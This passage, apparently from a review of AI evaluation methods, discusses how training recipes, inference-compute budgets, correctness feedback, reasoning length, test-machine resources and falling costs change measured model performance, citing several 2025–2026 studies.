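The learning-rate changes helped even when they raised the pretraining loss. A developer who picks the recipe with the lowest pretraining loss can therefore end up with a worse model after fine-tuning, and could not predict this from an accurate forecast of that loss.

These findings suggest that overtraining, like double descent, depends heavily on the training recipe. But the tests of remedies used very small models, and a remedy that delays the turning point may not eliminate it.

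Small runs can reveal the effect, but they do not yet show when it will begin in a larger model. OLMo-1B got worse after about 2.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,500 per parameter. Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in OLMo models with 7 billion parameters at up to 3 trillion tokens, or only about 430 per parameter. If the turning point depended only on this ratio, the larger models would reach it at about 17.5 trillion tokens. That is a rough guess, because the turning point also depends on the learning rates and the fine-tuning data. A more direct check is to save checkpoints during pretraining, fine-tune several of them and compare the results.

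## How performance changes with inference compute

A model's results also depend on its inference compute. A model that runs out of tokens fails the task even if it was close to a solution, so a larger token budget can raise its score without any change to the model. On some questions, though, models give worse answers when they reason for longer.

### Ways to spend more

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to let a model reason for longer before it answers. An agent can also take more steps, such as running a program, reading the error message and correcting the code. Or the model can attempt the task several times, and a vote, a checking program or another model can pick one of the answers. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also includes search over unfinished answers, which drops weak lines of reasoning early and continues the promising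 ones. These methods fail in different ways, so a test needs to specify the method as well as the token budget.

Repeated attempts are the easiest to analyse. If a model solves a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent, then

chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

chance that all k attempts succeed = pᵏ.

If a system succeeds on 70% of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%, and the chance that all five succeed is 0.7⁵, or 16.8%. The first figure matters to someone who needs only one success and can recognise it, such as a hacker, while the second matters to someone who needs the system to work every time.

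These figures apply to a single task. For a benchmark with an average success rate of 70%, the average alone only narrows the chance of at least one success in five attempts to between 70% and 99.8%, and the chance of five successes to between 16.8% and 70%. Both are 70%, however many attempts the model gets, if it solves 70% of the tasks every time and never solves the rest. They are 99.8% and 16.8% if every task has a 70% chance of success. Any other mix falls between these cases.

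More attempts can also make the final answer worse if the checker is imperfect. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, 39% are wrong and the checker detects the error, and 1% are wrong but get the checker's highest score. The system picks a right answer if it has at least one and no undetected errors, which has probability 0.99ᴺ − 0.39ᴺ for N attempts. This probability is 60% for one attempt, 94% for five and 37% for a hundred. Hariri and colleagues note that researchers have observed such reversals when a learned score is used to select the answer.

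### Budgets 10 to 1,000 times the usual

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measures how scores grow with the inference compute budget. The study comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Its main experiment ran six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on five benchmarks. Existing results from two cybersecurity tests brought the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks.

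The budgets were roughly 10 to 1,000 times the usual defaults, although some published tests of coding agents had already used budgets nearly as large. Each model made five attempts at each task in each version of the experiment. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but the attempt ended if it kept submitting the same one. When the record grew too long, the software replaced older text with a summary.

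| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Average gain (points) | Models still improving at the largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | All six |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Some |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Mostly the newer ones |
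| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | One or two of six |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | None |
| Short hacking challenges | – | 50 million | – | All ten |
| The Last Ones (a 32-step simulated attack) | – | 100 million | – | Three of five |

*Results from McFadyen and colleagues. The gain is the rise from the top of the usual budget range to the largest budget.*

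A score that is still rising at the largest budget is only a lower bound on the best case. However, the threshold for "still rising" was low. Two extra solutions in the second half of the budget were enough on a benchmark of 100 tasks with five attempts each. FrontierMath had 12 problems in this study, so its gain of 11.7 points is about one and a half problems.

Even when longer attempts stop improving performance, the system may not have reached its upper bound, because the same tokens might achieve more if the tester divided them differently. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts that each had a tenth of the token budget, counting a success if at least one of the ten succeeded. On HealthBench, where longer attempts had barely improved performance, the success rate was 50.1% with one long attempt and 78.4% with ten short ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, it rose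 from 41.7% to 60.6%. The gains on the other three benchmarks were between 3 and 6 points, but on FrontierMath three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts.

The curves also cannot fall, because once a model has submitted a correct answer, the study counts the attempt as a success at every larger budget, even if the model later replaces that answer with a wrong one. The curves therefore estimate the best case and cannot show harm from extra compute. When the researchers scored only the first or the last submission, in the version without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

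### What correctness feedback adds

In one version of the experiment, the software reported whether each of the model's answers was correct. In the other, it confirmed only that the answer was saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, submissions after the first raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points. Feedback had no statistically clear effect on the other three benchmarks.

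Feedback helps because the model can keep trying until a guess is right. Suppose each guess has a 20% chance of being right, independently of the others. With ten guesses and someone to confirm the right one, the model succeeds 89% of the time, while a user who has no answer key and takes the first guess gets a right answer only 20% of the time.

Even the scores without feedback are too high for such a user, because they count any correct submission. This amounts to using the answer key to choose the answer after the model has finished. In a small trial, another language model chose among the answers well enough to recover much of the difference on some benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues consider feedback realistic for tasks whose answers a computer can check, but less so for open-ended expert questions.

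### The budget changes the estimated speed of progress

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate on its hacking challenges by about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks went unsolved at 10 million tokens but were solved at 50 million. Under this pattern, high success rates require very large token budgets. If a model goes from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, the next 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens.

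The cost per success is lowest at an intermediate token budget. AISI calculated this cost by dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. It was high at small budgets, which produced few successes, and fell as the budget grew. It then rose again because the extra tokens mostly went to attempts that had already failed in some way.

The budget also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. One common measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes at a set success rate, such as 80%. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models' 80% time horizon on hacking tasks was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.

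In AISI's data, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones where the newest models have the most to gain. For models released within the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated that the time horizon doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget. A trend 60% steeper would mean a doubling every 2.9 months.

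### Trading training compute for inference compute

The capability boundary counts only training compute, so it matters how much training a developer can replace with longer reasoning. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute (1.4 orders of magnitude) to reach the same score. Villalobos and Atkinson had earlier estimated 10 to 100 times as much.

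The token counts in the example give a smaller figure. On GPQA Diamond, the models with less training needed 1.6 million tokens to match a score the others reached with 111,300, a factor of 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. A smaller model also uses less compute per token. If the number of parameters grows as the square root of training compute, the smaller model has about a third as many parameters, so 14 times the tokens use only about 4.5 times the compute.

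The exchange rate is rough because the comparison pools models from different developers, and it varies by task. Of two GPT-OSS models released on the same day, the larger gained about five times as much per extra token on a scientific programming test, while the smaller gained more on a test of customer-service tasks. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, performance also levelled off beyond some number of tokens. A cap on training compute therefore doesn't fix a model's score, but extra inference can make up for only a limited amount of missing training.

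### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues asked models simple counting questions, such as how many fruits someone with an apple and an orange has. The answer was always two, but the prompt also contained one to five irrelevant statements, such as probabilities or code.

With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 answered almost every question correctly. With longer reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% on questions with mathematical distractors, and to about 80% on questions with code distractors. On questions with five mathematical distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest. In their written reasoning, models tried to use every detail in the prompt, and sometimes considered the simple answer before returning to the distractors.

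The effect depends on the task. Longer reasoning did not lower performance in this way on standard arithmetic tests, including GSM8K. It also did little harm on the contest tasks where larger models had performed worse than smaller ones, so a task can show inverse scaling with model size but not with reasoning length.

A simple model shows how accuracy can rise and then fall. Suppose that at each step of reasoning, a model that has not yet found the solution has a 20% chance of finding it, and that each step also has a 1% chance of introducing an error that the model never corrects. After n steps, its accuracy is

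(1 − 0.8ⁿ) · 0.99ⁿ.

This is 64% after 5 steps, peaks at 83% after 14 and falls to 61% after 50. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes an explanation of this kind, in which errors build up at a rate that depends on each step's difficulty, but it proposes that they come from limited attention capacity.

### Is length the cause or a symptom?

Long answers can be less accurate than short ones even if reasoning for longer never does harm. Suppose a model uses 2,000 tokens on easy questions and gets 90% right, and 10,000 tokens on hard ones and gets 30% right. Its long answers are much less accurate because the questions are harder, so cutting them short would not help. Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, tested 19 open models, some at several reasoning settings, and let each stop when it chose. On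 average, 97% of them spent more compute on wrong answers than on right ones.

Gema and colleagues used two methods to test whether longer reasoning causes errors or only accompanies them. In the first, they told the model how much to reason. In the second, they gave no such instruction, collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. The second method compares answers to the same question, so differences in difficulty between questions can't explain the result. But confusion in the model could still cause both the longer reasoning and the error.

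R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% only when it chose its own reasoning length, so longer reasoning may not have caused much of the fall. The same applies to the logic puzzles. At least seven of nine models did worse in their longer answers, but when the researchers set the reasoning budget, accuracy rose for at least three models and showed no clear trend for five. Opus 4's accuracy on the counting questions fell whether the model or the researchers set the length, which is better evidence that longer reasoning lowered accuracy. But an instruction to think harder may also lead a model to treat an easy question as difficult.

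Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, controlled the length of reasoning more directly. They added the word "Wait" whenever a model was about to stop before reaching its budget, and made it answer when it reached the budget. They tested two older open models with 32 billion parameters on 60 problems from the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025.

| Reasoning tokens | 500 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
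|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 28.2% | 37.8% | 46.5% | 53.8% | 55.8% | 54.9% |

*Accuracy of the DeepSeek-R1 model with 32 billion parameters on AIME, from Zhou and colleagues.*

Accuracy fell by 0.9 points after 12,000 tokens, or about half of one problem. Zhou and colleagues call the fall statistically significant, but their answer counts are hard to reconcile with their reported accuracy. Between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, they count 61 answers that changed from right to wrong and only 43 from wrong to right, yet the reported accuracy rose by 1.1 points. The results are much stronger evidence that gains shrink as the budget grows than that accuracy peaks at 12,000 tokens. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy fell further, from 55.6% at 10,000 tokens to 53.1% at 16,000, or about five of 198 questions.

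### Do newer models still overthink?

*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (October 2026) finds larger losses. It estimates how accurate a model's answer would be at successive stages of its reasoning. For six open models, including GPT-OSS-20B and two versions of Qwen3, final accuracy was 5.6 to 13.4 points below its peak. The loss averaged 17 points on GPQA but only 1.8 on the mathematics benchmark MATH, even though models continued well past the peak on both. Some of the measured loss may be due to chance, since the highest of many noisy estimates will usually exceed the last one. Users also couldn't recover the whole loss, because finding the best stopping point requires knowing the correct answers.

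All six of those models date from 2025, and there is less evidence on the leading models of 2026. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists Claude Opus 5's score on Humanity's Last Exam as 54.4% at its second-highest effort setting and 54.9% at its highest. The extra reasoning added only half a percentage point, but it did no visible harm. This test has no deliberate distractors, so the result doesn't show whether they would still make newer models miscount the fruit.

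Performance can peak at a certain length of reasoning within a single call to a model and still improve as total compute grows. McFadyen and colleagues limited each call to 16,000 reasoning tokens, the level at which earlier tests had reported that performance on Humanity's Last Exam peaked. Models that made many such calls and could revise their answers still improved with total budgets of millions of tokens. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that extra compute works best when it produces varied attempts and there is a reliable way to judge them.

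### Memory and time limits on the test machine

An agent that writes and runs programs also needs memory and time on the test machine. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six levels of resources. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than at the strictest level, which stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount.

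Giving agents up to three times the recommended resources mainly prevented crashes. The share of tasks that failed because of the machine fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed, since most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, machine failures fell by another 1.6 percentage points while the success rate rose by almost 4, because agents could use methods that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, for example, some models began by installing a large set of standard tools. Under a tight limit, they ran out of memory before writing any of the solution, but a model that wrote the mathematics from scratch could still succeed.

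The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. SWE-bench scores rose with each increase in memory, so the relationship seems close to monotone, unlike that for batch size. Testing the smallest and largest memory settings should therefore give a fair estimate of the range of performance that memory alone can cause.

Time limits make the score depend on server speed. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that a 3.3-hour limit on Terminal-Bench allows about 7.3 million tokens, so a server half as fast would allow about 3.7 million. Anthropic noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because of traffic on its servers, but did not measure this effect.

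One remedy is to set the limits so high that they rarely matter. In version 4.0, Terminal-Bench adopted Anthropic's method, ran the tasks with ample resources, and then chose limits that did not affect the results. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, and the leading models rarely run out of time.

Some variation remains even on the same machine. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on a version of SWE-bench. The same system's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. A tester who compares two budgets or memory limits with one run each could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the budget or limit.

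### Why bounds stated in money expire

Testers sometimes state a budget in money, because cost determines who can afford a given result. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, tracked the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. A score of 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about $0.30 per question with OpenAI's o3 in early 2025, and $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later.

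Suppose a tester finds that carrying out a certain attack with an AI system costs at least $10,000, and concludes that nobody with a $1,000 budget can do it. If the cost falls 13-fold per year, the conclusion becomes false after about eleven months. The cost of reaching a given score falls fastest when the score is first reached, at about 75-fold per year, and slows to 4.7-fold per year two years later. At those rates, the conclusion would become false after about six months and 18 months, respectively.

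Other estimates of the yearly fall in cost differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites 3.23-fold on AIME 2024 and 24.5-fold on MATH500, while Ruiloba Portilla's median for a broad index of benchmarks is 73-fold. None of these figures covers long agent tasks such as hacking, whose cost may fall at a different rate.

Falling prices do not invalidate a bound stated in tokens for one named model, but the bound may not hold for the next model. McFadyen and colleagues found that, on four of six benchmarks, newer models needed fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve.
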